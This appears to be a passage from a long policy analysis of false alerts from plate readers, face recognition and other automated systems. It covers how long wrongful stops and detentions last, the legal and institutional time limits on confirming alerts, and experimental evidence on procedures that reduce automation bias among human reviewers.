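At least four of the 37 entries on the Institute for Justice's list of incidents involve a vehicle that police had forgotten to take off a hot list. In one, from 2018, California officers held Brian Hofer and his brother at gunpoint on their way to see their parents for Thanksgiving. Their rental car had been stolen, but police had already recovered it. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* also describes this incident.

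The Institute for Justice attributes only about a third of its cases to machine errors and the rest to people who entered wrong information or misread the results. In Roseville, machine misreads made up most of the alerts. Both could be true. Officers who catch a machine misread in time avoid a wrongful stop, so bad records are probably more common among wrongful stops than among false alerts.

### How long each action lasted

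The times in the table below do not all measure the same thing. Where nobody has published when contrary information reached the police, the table gives the length of the stop or the time in jail.

| Alert | Kind | First contrary information | Who had it | Time to release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun at Kenwood High School, 2025 | Probabilistic | Reviewers cancelled the alert | School safety staff and a police facilitator | At least 17 minutes | Baltimore County Public Schools |
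| Newell's truck, second stop, 2026 | Record-based, stale | The police had found the truck and given it back | Milwaukee police | Not published | Brookfield Police Department, CBS 58 |
| Parra, red Alfa Romeo, 2025 | Probabilistic | Time of the photograph (alleged) | San Diego police | Nearly a month | Times of San Diego |
| Couple in Sherwood, 2026 | Probabilistic | Last letter of the plate | Anyone behind the car | Several minutes | Institute for Justice |
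| Feder's Range Rover, 2026 | Record-based, wrong from the start | Full plate number | Officers at the scene | Not published | FOX 9 |
| Esterdahl's Range Rover, 2026 | Record-based, wrong from the start | Full plate number and the driver's papers | The officer and the driver | About 90 minutes (whole stop) | Pickup Truck Talk |
| Dausman's truck, 2026 | Record-based, wrong from the start | Local police found that he was not the wanted man | Cherry Hills Village police | Alerts still live when last reported | Wilkins |
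| Richardson, face match | Probabilistic | Time sheets | His attorney | Up to 86 days (time in jail) | Reason |
| Lipps, face match, 2025 | Probabilistic | Tattoos on the video (alleged), then bank records | Fargo police (alleged), then her lawyer | Five to six months (time in jail) | Biometric Update, Origo |
| UK Child Benefit, 2025 | Probabilistic, from incomplete travel records | Payroll records, for many families | HMRC | Over two months for 7% of accepted claims | National Audit Office |

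Biometric Update variously reports that Lipps spent four, five and six months in jail. Lipps was arrested in July and released on 24 December, so the time in jail was between 146 and 176 days.

The police cases differ most between people whom officers released at the roadside and people who went to jail. An officer at the roadside can end the stop alone, as soon as a dispatcher or another police force answers. Once a person is in jail, evidence that the alert was wrong usually has to go through a lawyer to a prosecutor, and equally clear evidence can take months to have any effect. The Institute for Justice lists three other people who spent 12, 13 and 30 days in jail after plate-reader errors, and the one who spent 13 days got out when her lawyer proved her innocence. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on a face match in 2024. He showed that he was not at the bank, but Kentucky prosecutors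 did not drop a charge against him until the following year. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge has since allowed his lawsuit to go ahead.

The last few minutes before an officer takes someone to jail are therefore a good time to recheck the alert. In San Diego, rechecking would have meant comparing two clocks.

A stop can do a lot of harm even when the driver is soon released. In nearly two-thirds of the Institute for Justice's cases, officers pointed their guns before they realised the error. If we use the harms assumed for the hatchback, ordering an innocent driver out at gunpoint does as much harm as 20 minutes in handcuffs. On that basis, most of the harm in Sherwood came in the first few seconds, and only an earlier first check could have prevented it.

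None of these durations is typical, because mistakes that officers correct quickly rarely make the news. As an invented example, suppose that police make 1,000 wrongful stops, of which 900 end within ten minutes and 100 last over an hour. If journalists report 1% of the short stops and 30% of the long ones, the news will include 9 short stops and 30 long ones. About 77% of the reported stops will have lasted over an hour, compared with 10% of all the wrongful stops. Lawsuits probably overrepresent long cases too, since someone who lost a month is more likely to sue than someone who lost ten minutes.

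The Child Benefit figures do not have this problem, because the National Audit Office counted every enquiry in the first rollout, including those that HMRC settled quickly and newspapers would not have reported. The figures show that slow release can affect thousands of people at once when an organisation acts on alerts in bulk, but we cannot infer from them how long a police stop usually lasts.

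The cases also leave out the opposite mistake, dismissing a true alert or letting a guilty person go too soon. The Institute for Justice collects only errors that harmed innocent people, and an officer who waves on a stolen car may never find out. A Baltimore County councilman says that officials showed him examples of Omnilert helping to prevent "bad outcomes", but the joint statement from the school system and the police doesn't describe any of them. Hospitals can count the patients an alert system or its users missed, because those patients later turn out to have sepsis. The police have no such record of the drivers they released by mistake, so these cases can show where people acted on false alerts for too long, but not how many true alerts they would have dismissed by releasing people sooner.

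## Time limits in law and in operating rules

An institution can't work out what time limit to set from the case reports, because nobody counts the guilty people who would go free under a shorter limit. Some institutions have had to choose a limit anyway, in minutes, hours or days.

### Ten minutes to confirm a hit

Before police make an arrest or a seizure based on a hit in the national crime database, they must ask another agency to confirm the hit. The FBI's rules of July 2026 give that agency ten minutes to answer an urgent request and an hour to answer a routine one. A request is urgent if the hit is the only reason for holding a suspect, or if something else about the case calls for a quick answer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *24x7 Hit Confirmation Requirements* (2020) gives two examples of routine requests: a suspect already in custody on local charges, and stolen property that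 officers have found without a suspect.

Having two limits makes sense. An hour's wait for an answer does little harm to a person who would be in custody anyway on another charge, while a driver held only because of the hit would otherwise be free to leave. But the FBI's rules don't include a reason for setting the urgent limit at ten minutes rather than five or twenty.

An agency can also meet the deadline without confirming anything. Police send these requests over a network called Nlets, whose *Hit Confirmation Transactions (YQ/YR)* defines a response as either confirming the record or giving a time when the agency will confirm it. If the answer is "in process", the agency must say how many hours it needs, and the procedure sets no maximum. The officer who radios about the hatchback at 10:05 might learn by 10:15 only that the agency needs two hours.

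If no reply comes in time, the officer's agency sends a second request and copies in the state officials who oversee access to the database. The official responsible for the agency that hasn't replied must then take action that includes cancelling the record. A third request also goes to the FBI. Cancelling the record is a sensible penalty, because other police forces shouldn't act on entries that an agency can't back up. However, the FBI's procedure does not include an instruction to release the driver when the ten minutes are up. Two unanswered urgent requests take 20 minutes, and the driver may spend all of that time in handcuffs.

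The rule doesn't cover the stop either. Officers can stop the car first and ask for confirmation while the driver waits, so they may already have drawn their guns when the ten minutes begin.

### Up to five months for a forgotten record

An agency must remove a record as soon as it has documents showing that the record is no longer valid. Validation, the review due at 60 to 90 days and then about once a year, is meant to catch records the agency forgot to remove. During validation, the agency must check its documents and consult the victim, the court or another suitable source. If it can't reach the victim, it uses the best information it has to decide whether to keep the record.

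A forgotten entry can remain active well past the 90 days. Suppose police enter a stolen car in October 2026, find it within a week and forget to clear the record. The entry comes up for validation at the start of January 2027. If the agency does nothing, it gets a warning in early February, and the system retires the record in early March. For four to five months after the car is found, any plate reader using the list could correctly match it to an entry that should have been cleared.

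An entry can last much longer in a state that has opted out of the later reviews for vehicles and other property. If police there recover a car after four months and forget to remove the entry, no further review is due, and the entry stays until its retention period ends. The FBI's rules do not give a reason for the exception. It may exist because a court can withdraw a warrant at any time, so warrants need repeated checks, while a theft report changes only if someone finds the property. But stolen cars are often found, which makes their records stale.

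A yearly or even a 60-day cycle is too slow to catch many errors. In one of the cases below, a court issued a warrant and cancelled it, and police then arrested someone on it, all within 23 days.

### How long a stop may last

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and stopping a car counts as a seizure. The Supreme Court has declined to limit stops to a fixed number of minutes. In *United States v. Sharpe* (1985), it accepted a 20-minute stop and asked whether the police had diligently pursued an investigation likely to confirm or dispel their suspicions quickly.

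Police may not extend a traffic stop to bring in a dog unless they reasonably suspect another crime. In the leading case, an officer gave a driver a warning ticket and returned his documents, then asked to walk a police dog around the car. The driver refused. The officer made him wait for a second officer and then led the dog around the car, and it alerted to drugs. This took seven or eight minutes (UNC School of Government, 2015). The US Supreme Court ruled for the driver by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015).

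In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a traffic stop becomes unlawful once it lasts longer than the officer in fact needs for its purpose. Investigating other things therefore makes the stop unlawful if it adds time. The Court rejected the government's argument that an officer who finishes the traffic business quickly should be allowed some extra time to investigate.

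The narrow purpose of an alert stop is to find out whether the alert is true. The officer who stopped the hatchback kept the driver for 19 minutes after the dispatcher answered. Unless the officer had learned something else suspicious, nearly all of that time would be hard to defend under *Rodriguez*, where an extra seven or eight minutes was too long.

### The plate nobody read

Judge Sessions (2014), in *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco*, dealt with the beginning of a stop rather than its end, which *Rodriguez* limits. On the night of 30 March 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco patrol car misread a 3 as a 7 on the plate of Denise Green's burgundy Lexus and flagged the car as stolen. The photograph was too blurred to read, and the officers in the patrol car already had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the alert to other officers. A dispatcher confirmed that the misread number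 was on the list, but that number belonged to a grey GMC truck.

Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard all this and saw Green drive past. He read the first three characters of her plate, which matched. He followed her while he waited for backup and stopped behind her at a red light with nothing blocking his view, but he never read the other four characters. At least four officers then pointed guns at Green, and Kim handcuffed her on her knees. They searched her and the car before Kim ran the full plate and found that the Lexus was hers and nobody had reported it stolen. Green said the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes, though the police said it was much shorter.

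The city accepted that an unconfirmed alert alone does not amount to reasonable suspicion, but argued that Kim could assume the first officers had compared the plate. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, thought a jury could disagree, because no policy made either officer responsible for the comparison, the first officers never claimed to have made it, and Kim knew that the car was the wrong make and colour. An officer who gets too little detail from colleagues has a continuing duty to ask. The court held that a jury should decide whether the stop was lawful and whether the guns and handcuffs had turned it into an unlawful arrest.

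The city's lawyers also suggested that a truck's plate on a Lexus points to a thief who has switched plates. Thieves do switch plates, so the wrong make is weaker evidence against an alert than was assumed in the hatchback example. But the argument works only if the plate on the car is the one on the list, and Kim could have checked that in seconds. The threshold in the theory section for acting without a check that short was about 95%.

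Police Magazine's *Why You Should Double Check for Accuracy* (2014), by the prosecutor and former police officer Devallis Rutledge, discusses *Green* alongside a case in which an officer mistyped one digit of a licence plate. The wrong number matched a stolen vehicle of similar description, and officers held Robert Tolan at gunpoint outside his home. His parents came out and said the car was the family's. Nobody rechecked the number, and during the confrontation a sergeant shot Tolan in the lung and liver. The Supreme Court later revived the family's lawsuit.

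Rutledge advises officers to double-check a report before acting if the situation permits, and otherwise to "control, then verify". The second approach is good advice for officers who have already begun a stop. Parents in pyjamas were stronger evidence of a mistake than a claim of ownership, which a thief could also make, and retyping the plate would have settled the question in a minute. As a general rule, "control, then verify" is riskier, because taking control at gunpoint is often the most harmful part of the stop.

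### Once the suspicion has gone

Officers took off Green's handcuffs promptly after Kim ran the plate, but they made her stay until they had finished their paperwork about the stop. Courts generally don't let police keep investigating someone once the reason for the stop is gone. In *United States v. McSwain* (1994), a trooper stopped a car to check its temporary registration sticker and saw, as he walked up, that the sticker was valid, but he questioned the driver anyway. The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that he could explain the stop to the driver but could not go on to ask for documents and travel plans. By that standard, the officers should have let Green leave and done the paperwork without her.

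Similarly, the Ninth Circuit said in *United States v. Ortiz-Hernandez* (2005) that police who have arrested someone without a warrant must release the person if new information removes probable cause.

An arrest on a warrant is different because a judge has already found probable cause. A federal appeals court held in 1999, on the facts before it, that officers who had arrested the man named in a valid warrant did not have to release him themselves when they came to believe he was innocent. Under this approach, a jailer who learns that a prisoner is the wrong man may have no constitutional duty to release him. This helps explain why Lipps and Richardson, who were both being held for another state, were released so slowly.

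### Three days over a New Year's weekend

The 1999 ruling rests on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baker v. McCollan* (1979). Leonard McCollan had obtained a copy of his brother Linnie's driving licence with his own picture on it. When police in Potter County, Texas, arrested him on drug charges, he gave Linnie's name, and after his release on bail a court issued a warrant in that name. On 26 December 1972, police in Dallas stopped Linnie for running a red light and found the warrant. He protested that they had the wrong man. Potter County deputies collected him on 30 December and kept him in jail until 2 January, when officials compared him with a photograph of the wanted man and let him go.

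The database match was correct, and the person was correctly identified as the Linnie McCollan whose name and date of birth were on file. Only the photograph, which the county had in its files all along, could show the mistake.

The court held that Linnie McCollan had no claim under the Constitution. A sheriff acting on a valid warrant need not investigate every claim of innocence, because judges and juries decide those. The justices accepted that a protesting prisoner could not be held indefinitely, and assumed that detention might become unconstitutional "after the lapse of a certain amount of time". They set no limit, but held that three days over a New Year's weekend did not violate the Constitution. They noted that McCollan might still have a claim for false imprisonment under state law.

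This sets a minimum that officials must meet, and good practice should be much stricter. Suppose a jailer is 99% sure of having the right person. Postponing the photograph comparison for three days (4,320 minutes) then causes an average of 43 minutes of wrongful imprisonment per prisoner, while the comparison takes a few minutes. Even if the jailer is 99.9% sure, comparing immediately prevents about four minutes of it per prisoner, so the comparison should be a routine part of admission.

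Later courts have treated the three days as something like a rule. The Eleventh Circuit (2023) relied on *Baker* when it ruled against David Sosa, whom Florida deputies had jailed for three days on a warrant for another man of the same name. Golde, in *Florida man contests three-day rule in case of jailing over mistaken identity*, describes Sosa's attempt to have the Supreme Court reconsider. The Institute for Justice (2024) says that the same police department had arrested him on the same warrant four years earlier. If anyone had recorded then that he was not the wanted David Sosa, the second arrest should have been much easier to resolve.

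### Forty-eight hours to see a judge

The Supreme Court held in 1975 that a judge must "promptly" review the grounds for an arrest made without a warrant, and it later set a specific time limit. Riverside County, California, had combined this review with a prisoner's first court appearance and didn't count weekends or holidays. Someone arrested late in the week could wait five days, or a week at Thanksgiving.

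In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the court held by five votes to four that a review within 48 hours of arrest is generally prompt enough. After that, the government has to show an emergency or other extraordinary circumstance, which does not include a weekend. A shorter delay can still be unlawful if, for example, police are using it to look for evidence to justify the arrest. The majority called the limit a compromise between the prisoner's liberty and the practical demands on police and courts, and said counties needed some certainty about what the Constitution required. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought 24 hours was enough to complete the necessary steps after an arrest.

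The 48-hour review is a weak check on a false alert. The judge can decide on written statements and hearsay, without hearing from the prisoner. If an officer writes that a database lists the car as stolen, the judge sees the same alert again, not independent evidence. People arrested on a warrant don't get this review, because a judge approved the arrest in advance. In face recognition cases, that judge may have seen little evidence beyond the match and a line-up based on it.

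### Evidence found through a stale warrant

When police find drugs or a gun during an unlawful search, American courts can keep the evidence out of the trial. This exclusionary rule gives police a reason to obey the Fourth Amendment. Defendants have argued that it should also give officials a reason to keep their records current.

In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed evidence from an arrest based on a cancelled warrant. A Phoenix officer had stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street, arrested him because the patrol car's computer showed a warrant, and found marijuana. A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier. A clerk should have phoned the sheriff's office to have it removed, but neither the court nor the sheriff's office had any record of a call. The justices reasoned that the exclusionary rule exists to deter police misconduct,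 that court clerks have no stake in convicting anyone, and that the officer had acted reasonably in trusting the computer. The chief clerk had testified that such a mistake happened once every three or four years.

Justice O'Connor agreed but stressed that the case involved a clerk who had not followed established procedures. She added that police could not reasonably rely on a system that had no way of keeping its records accurate over time and routinely led to false arrests.

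*Herring v. United States* (Roberts, 2009) extended the result to mistakes by police staff. In July 2004, an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, learned that Bennie Dean Herring had come to collect something from his impounded truck, and asked a clerk to look for warrants. Neighbouring Dale County had one in its computer. While the clerk waited for her counterpart there to fax a copy, the investigator followed Herring out and arrested him. A search found methamphetamine in his pocket and a pistol in his vehicle. The Dale County clerk couldn't find the paper warrant, so she called the court and learned that it had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier. She passed this on within 10 to 15 minutes, but the police had already made the arrest and search.

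Roberts wrote that the Coffee County officers "did nothing improper", and pointed out that the error came to light so quickly because they had asked for the fax. But they didn't wait for it, though they were already following Herring and could have followed him for another quarter of an hour. The drugs and the gun do not justify the arrest, because the officers did not know about them when they chose not to wait.

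The arrests of Evans and Herring both violated the Fourth Amendment, as the prosecution accepted. An officer's honest belief in a stale record therefore doesn't make an arrest lawful, but it usually makes the evidence admissible. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in *Herring*, argued that innocent people, who have no evidence to exclude and seldom win damages, would suffer most.

*Herring* leaves an exception for cases where police have been reckless in maintaining a warrant system. That could matter in a place like Brookfield, where an officer described outdated alerts as a "constant issue". If a police force knows that its list, or a neighbour's, is often out of date, it will have more trouble calling the next error isolated negligence.

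### Limits outside American criminal law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and obliges their providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call this probably the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and find almost nothing in the drafting history to explain why it names only this one. They also note that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias appears in the organisation using the system, where workload and training help to cause it. A breach would be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody can say what an unbiased overseer would have concluded.

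The article sets a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Those areas include many of the uses where a false match would do the most harm. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 delayed these duties for biometric systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

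Article 14 sets no time limit but requires a check before any action, however long the check takes. Two people comparing faces might catch a poor match, but they would not have caught the mistake in Lipps's case if the picture on the fake identity card resembled her.

The EU sets deadlines for ETIAS, a travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa. A computer compares each application with security databases and screening rules. If it finds a possible match, staff at a central unit have 12 hours to check whether the data refer to the applicant, and they delete any false hit. If the data do refer to the applicant, or if doubt remains, officials in a member state assess the case. The applicant should have a decision within 96 hours of applying, or longer if officials ask for more information or an interview. The rules therefore separate checking that it is the right person from deciding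 what the record means, whereas in American hit confirmation a single message to one agency covers both.

Since October 2024, British banks that suspect a payment is part of a fraud have been able to hold it until the end of the fourth business day after the customer's instruction, instead of the end of the next business day. They can do this only if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of that next business day and need the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. They must tell the customer about the delay unless the law forbids it, and they are liable for any interest or charges it causes the customer.

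That liability makes the bank bear some of $h$, the harm per minute of acting on a false alert. In the theory section's invented example, holding an honest payment cost $2 plus 5 cents a minute. Holding it for an extra three days would cost $218, which averages about $196 per alert if 90% of alerts are false. The bank's customers would still lose more, $500 per alert on average, if it sent every flagged $5,000 payment. But a half-hour phone call reduces the average cost of the hold to $3.15, so a bank should use the fourth day only when it cannot reach anyone sooner.

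Detroit's rule requires evidence rather than setting a time limit. In January 2020, its police arrested Robert Williams for a theft from a watch shop after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a security video. They held him for about 30 hours. Under a 2024 settlement of his lawsuit, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result, or only on that result and a photo line-up that came directly from it. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold the line-up. If Jacksonville had followed this rule, its police could not have treated the buyer's choice of Richardson from a line-up as confirmation.

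### Where the numbers come from

| Rule | Time allowed | What must happen | What the limit seems to depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI hit confirmation, urgent | 10 minutes | The agency confirms or rejects the record, or says how long it needs | Someone may be in custody only because of the hit |
| FBI hit confirmation, routine | 1 hour | The same | Waiting does less harm |
| FBI validation | 60 to 90 days, then about yearly | The agency checks that the record is still valid | A monthly administrative cycle |
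| US traffic stop | No number | Police finish what they stopped the driver for | The task |
| US arrest without a warrant | 48 hours | A judge reviews the grounds | How quickly courts can work |
| US arrest of the wrong person on a valid warrant | No number, but three days was not too long | Officials discover the mistake | The facts of one case |
| EU biometric match | No number | Two people confirm it before anyone acts | The evidence |
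| EU travel authorisation | 12 hours, within 96 hours overall | Staff check the match, then officials decide | The time staff need for each step |
| UK suspicious payment | End of the fourth business day | The bank investigates, then pays or refuses | The time needed to reach the customer or police |
| Detroit face match | No number | Police find independent evidence before an arrest | The evidence |

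These limits mostly depend on how long the institution takes to do the check. A prisoner may wait 48 hours for a judge, while an agency has ten minutes to answer an officer at the roadside. If the limits were based on the harm to an innocent person, jail would have one of the shortest. Basing them on the time a check takes is partly reasonable, since nobody can meet a deadline shorter than the check itself, but it also builds existing delays into the rule. Riverside County's old schedule was slow because its courts closed at weekends, when prisoners still needed a review.

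No calculation in the theory section gives a fixed period during which it is fine not to check. Where checking takes little time or effort, it should start at once, and a numerical limit makes sense only as a deadline for finishing. Some of these rules reflect this. An American officer who writes a ticket quickly doesn't earn extra time to hold the driver, police can't use the 48 hours to look for a justification, and a British bank may hold a payment only for as long as it needs to investigate.

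A fixed time limit has one advantage over a standard such as diligence: other people can tell when someone has missed it. They can use message times to check whether an agency replied within ten minutes, but not whether the officer was trying hard enough to resolve the matter.

The consequence of reaching a time limit can matter more than the limit's length. An unvalidated record is automatically removed from the FBI's database, even if the agency has forgotten it. A British bank must pay or refuse. After 48 hours, the government must justify the delay, and the prisoner no longer has to prove that it was unreasonable. In each case, the limit makes it harder for the institution to do nothing. Hit confirmation has the same effect on the record, which the state must cancel if the agency doesn't respond, but the driver at the roadside still depends on the officer to decide that the wait has gone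 on too long.

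## Review procedures and the evidence that they work

A deadline can make an agency reply within ten minutes without ensuring that anyone checks the record carefully first. Other procedures are meant to improve the check itself. Psychologists have tested several in experiments that apply before anyone acts on an alert, but there is much less evidence on procedures that apply once the action has begun.

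### Showing how likely an alert is to be true

A likelihood alarm has more levels than the on and off of a plain alarm, so people can see how likely each alert is to be true. A license plate reader could show a red alert when the software rates every character as almost certain, and a yellow one when a character could be either a B or an 8.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested the idea with 44 students, who monitored a simulated chemical plant while doing sums as a second task (*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, 2014). The system examined 100 containers, about 30 of them faulty, and gave 68 alerts. Students had five seconds after each alert to decide whether to repair the container, and they had no way to check.

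One group had only red alerts, 43% of which were true. A second group had the same number of alerts, split into 16 red (88% true) and 52 yellow (29% true). A third group had red (88% true), amber (50% true) and yellow (18% true) alerts.

Students with the plain alarm repaired 38 of the 68 containers. Those with two colours repaired all 16 red ones and 12 of the 52 yellow ones. Those with three colours repaired all 16 red ones, 12 of the 18 amber ones and 1 of the 34 yellow ones. These counts suggest about 22 unnecessary repairs with the plain alarm, 10 with two colours and 9 with three. Wiczorek and colleagues found that the two-colour and three-colour alarms both significantly reduced unnecessary repairs, but found no significant difference in missed faults.

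Students who ignored almost half of the plain alarms were acting reasonably. A needless repair lost them as many points as a missed fault, and most of the alarms were false, so they would have scored best on this task by ignoring every one. The colours gave the other groups a reason to act on some alerts and not others. The researchers point out that the three-colour group may have treated yellow as "no alarm". If so, a plain alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well.

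Likelihood alarms seem to be most useful when people can also check the alerts. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared likelihood alarms with plain alarms, each with and without access to the raw data. People did best with a likelihood alarm and a way to check it. Checking also helped people with a plain alarm respond to alerts, but they did worse at their other task, presumably because they could not tell which alerts most needed checking. Later experiments found no such advantage for likelihood alarms when checking took more effort.

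The levels also have to match people's understanding of them. The same sepsis score meant different things at different hospitals, so a label that is right in one place may mislead people elsewhere.

A useful label for a record-based alert would show the age of the entry and the date when someone last confirmed it. An officer who saw "stolen 70 days ago, never confirmed since" would have a reason to call before acting. The label would be easy to add, but no published experiment seems to have tested it.

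### Making a judgement before seeing the machine's

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they can follow a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the method to fields such as medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. In one common version used with AI, people record their own answer before they see the machine's.

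In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. In some conditions, workers saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

| Share of workers who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with a forcing step |
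|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, workers followed it 64% of the time with explanations and 48% of the time with a forcing step. People with no AI still did far better on those questions. The three forcing steps gave similar results, so the experiment does not show that recording an answer first works better than waiting.

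Whether people are better off with the AI depends on how often it is wrong. The figures in the table imply that an AI with explanations would improve workers' choices as long as it was wrong less than about 44% of the time, assuming workers behaved the same way at other error rates. With a forcing step, that limit would rise to about 55%.

Roseville's cameras misread the plate in 71% of alerts, which would exceed both limits. A dispatcher there could type the characters from the photograph without seeing the software's reading, and a computer could compare the typed plate with the hot list. This takes a few seconds, and a dispatcher who hasn't seen the software's B is less likely to mistake an 8 for one. Roseville's officers do something similar when they read the plate themselves and repeat it to the dispatcher, although they may already know what it is supposed to say.

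Workers found the forcing designs more complex, and those who put more trust in a system, or liked it more, tended to do worse when it was wrong. A police department that chooses software by asking officers which version they prefer might therefore choose the worse one. Forcing improved the full decision, including the choice of a replacement, only among people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking.

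Judging before seeing the AI's answer can also create new mistakes. Romeo and Conti describe research by Cabitza and colleagues in which some people who judged first stuck to their own answer when the AI disagreed, while others came to trust the AI too much after it had agreed with them. But in a study by Agudo and colleagues, which they also review, people who saw the AI's assessment first were more likely to go along with it when it was wrong.

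### Explanations and warnings

Romeo and Conti found that explanations from automated systems often fail to reduce automation bias and sometimes make it worse. In one study they review, radiologists saw coloured maps showing which areas of a mammogram had influenced an AI. The maps improved their accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the maps made them more likely to diagnose disease that wasn't there, probably because they concentrated on the coloured areas. Other studies found that complicated explanations added to people's mental load and that very simple ones could make them more vulnerable to errors. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

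This is less surprising if we think of a check as evidence from outside the alert. An explanation comes from the same system as the alert and may repeat its mistake. When a record is stale, the explanation can even be accurate. "This plate matches an entry for a stolen car" is true of the hatchback, but it doesn't help the officer find out that the entry is out of date.

Warning people that a system makes mistakes is even simpler. In the tissue-sample experiments by Vicente and Matute, the AI gave wrong advice on 10 of the 60 images, always on those with the same mix of light and dark cells. In the first experiment, students misclassified 13% of these images if they had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 20% if they had read that 80% were correct, and 29% if they had read neither. The first and last groups differed significantly only in the second half of the images with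 AI advice, and the two wordings did not differ significantly.

In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors on these images from about 30% to 17%. In the third experiment, with 243 people, the same warning made little difference. The error rate was 32% with the warning and 35% without it. People who did the task without any AI got 4% wrong.

Most people already knew that the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, students with no warning guessed that 22% of its advice was wrong, close to the true figure of 17%, but they still followed it more than the other students did. They seem to have lacked a way to tell which recommendations to doubt. A warning takes almost no effort to add and didn't make people reject good advice in the first experiment, so including one does no harm, but it offers very little protection as an organisation's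 main safeguard.

### Training people on failures

Letting people see a system fail can work better than telling them that it might. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 23 engineering students on a simulated spacecraft life-support system, like the one in the Berlin experiments described earlier. All the students had heard that the automated aid could fail and that they should check it. About half also saw it miss two of ten faults during training.

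In the test that followed, the aid worked properly for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had seen it fail in training, 18% overlooked this fault, compared with 80% of the others. When the aid later missed another fault, 18% and 22% overlooked it, respectively. The students who had not seen it fail in training had apparently learned the same lesson from its first miss in the test.

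At the end of the test, the aid raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. This time 74% of students acted on its advice, and the training made no difference. Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched more carefully while it was silent, but they did not check its diagnoses any more than the others did.

Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment in which an automated aid gave students wrong diagnoses during training. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but apparently did not watch more carefully when the aid gave no alert. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail.

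If this holds for police officers, practising on misread plates won't prepare them for stale records. Their training should include an exercise in which a car's plate, make and colour all match the hot list but the driver turns out to own it. The exercise would take minutes, but nobody appears to have tested it.

The students took the test straight after the training, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. That seems right if "prevent" means "eliminate", since 18% of the trained students still missed the fault. But an afternoon of training would be well worthwhile if it cut the error rate from 80% to 18%.

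### Accountability

People who expect to explain a decision may look harder for evidence before they make it. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used automated aids were more likely to verify them and made fewer errors. However, an employer cannot simply assign a sense of accountability, as Mosier and colleagues found with their pilots.

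Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success in 2000 when they held students accountable for accuracy. However, in work on hiring by Kupfer and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti review, stressing people's responsibility had no significant effect. People who knew that an AI could make mistakes checked its recommendations more. People who checked more thoroughly also made more accurate decisions.

The results may be mixed because people are held accountable for different things. An officer whose supervisor counts recovered cars has a reason to stop more cars. Requiring officers to record what evidence confirmed each alert, and when, gives them a reason to check. This would take perhaps a minute of paperwork per stop and would also produce the time-stamped records that the Los Angeles inspector general lacked.

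### A second reviewer

Suppose one reviewer wrongly approves 30% of false alerts. If a second reviewer works independently and both must approve, only 9% of false alerts get through. Now suppose the second reviewer knows the first one's verdict and half the time simply agrees with it. The share that gets through rises to about 20%, so the organisation pays for two reviewers and loses half of the benefit. (These figures are invented.)

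The Greek teachers' reluctance to move far from a colleague's wrong grade suggests this deference is common. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals. Two people looking at the same alert may each assume the other has checked it, as happened when the San Francisco officers stopped Denise Green.

Hiding the first verdict is easy, and the European Union's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match makes most sense if neither sees the other's answer. But two people who look at the same blurry picture of a crisp packet may still both mistake it for a gun, because their evidence isn't independent. It is better for them to use different evidence. For example, one could examine the image while the other phones someone who can see the student.

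A second reviewer also rejects some true alerts. If two reviewers each approve 90% of true alerts and judge independently, both will approve only 81%. An organisation that requires both to agree can limit this loss by having a third person settle disagreements, or by letting one reviewer authorise a mild action such as following a car and requiring two for a gunpoint stop.

### Authority to stop

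Once the action has begun, the person who notices a mistake may be a junior officer, a jailer or a school secretary. A rule that lets anyone present stop the action would shorten the time to release, because the evidence would not first have to reach whoever gave the order.

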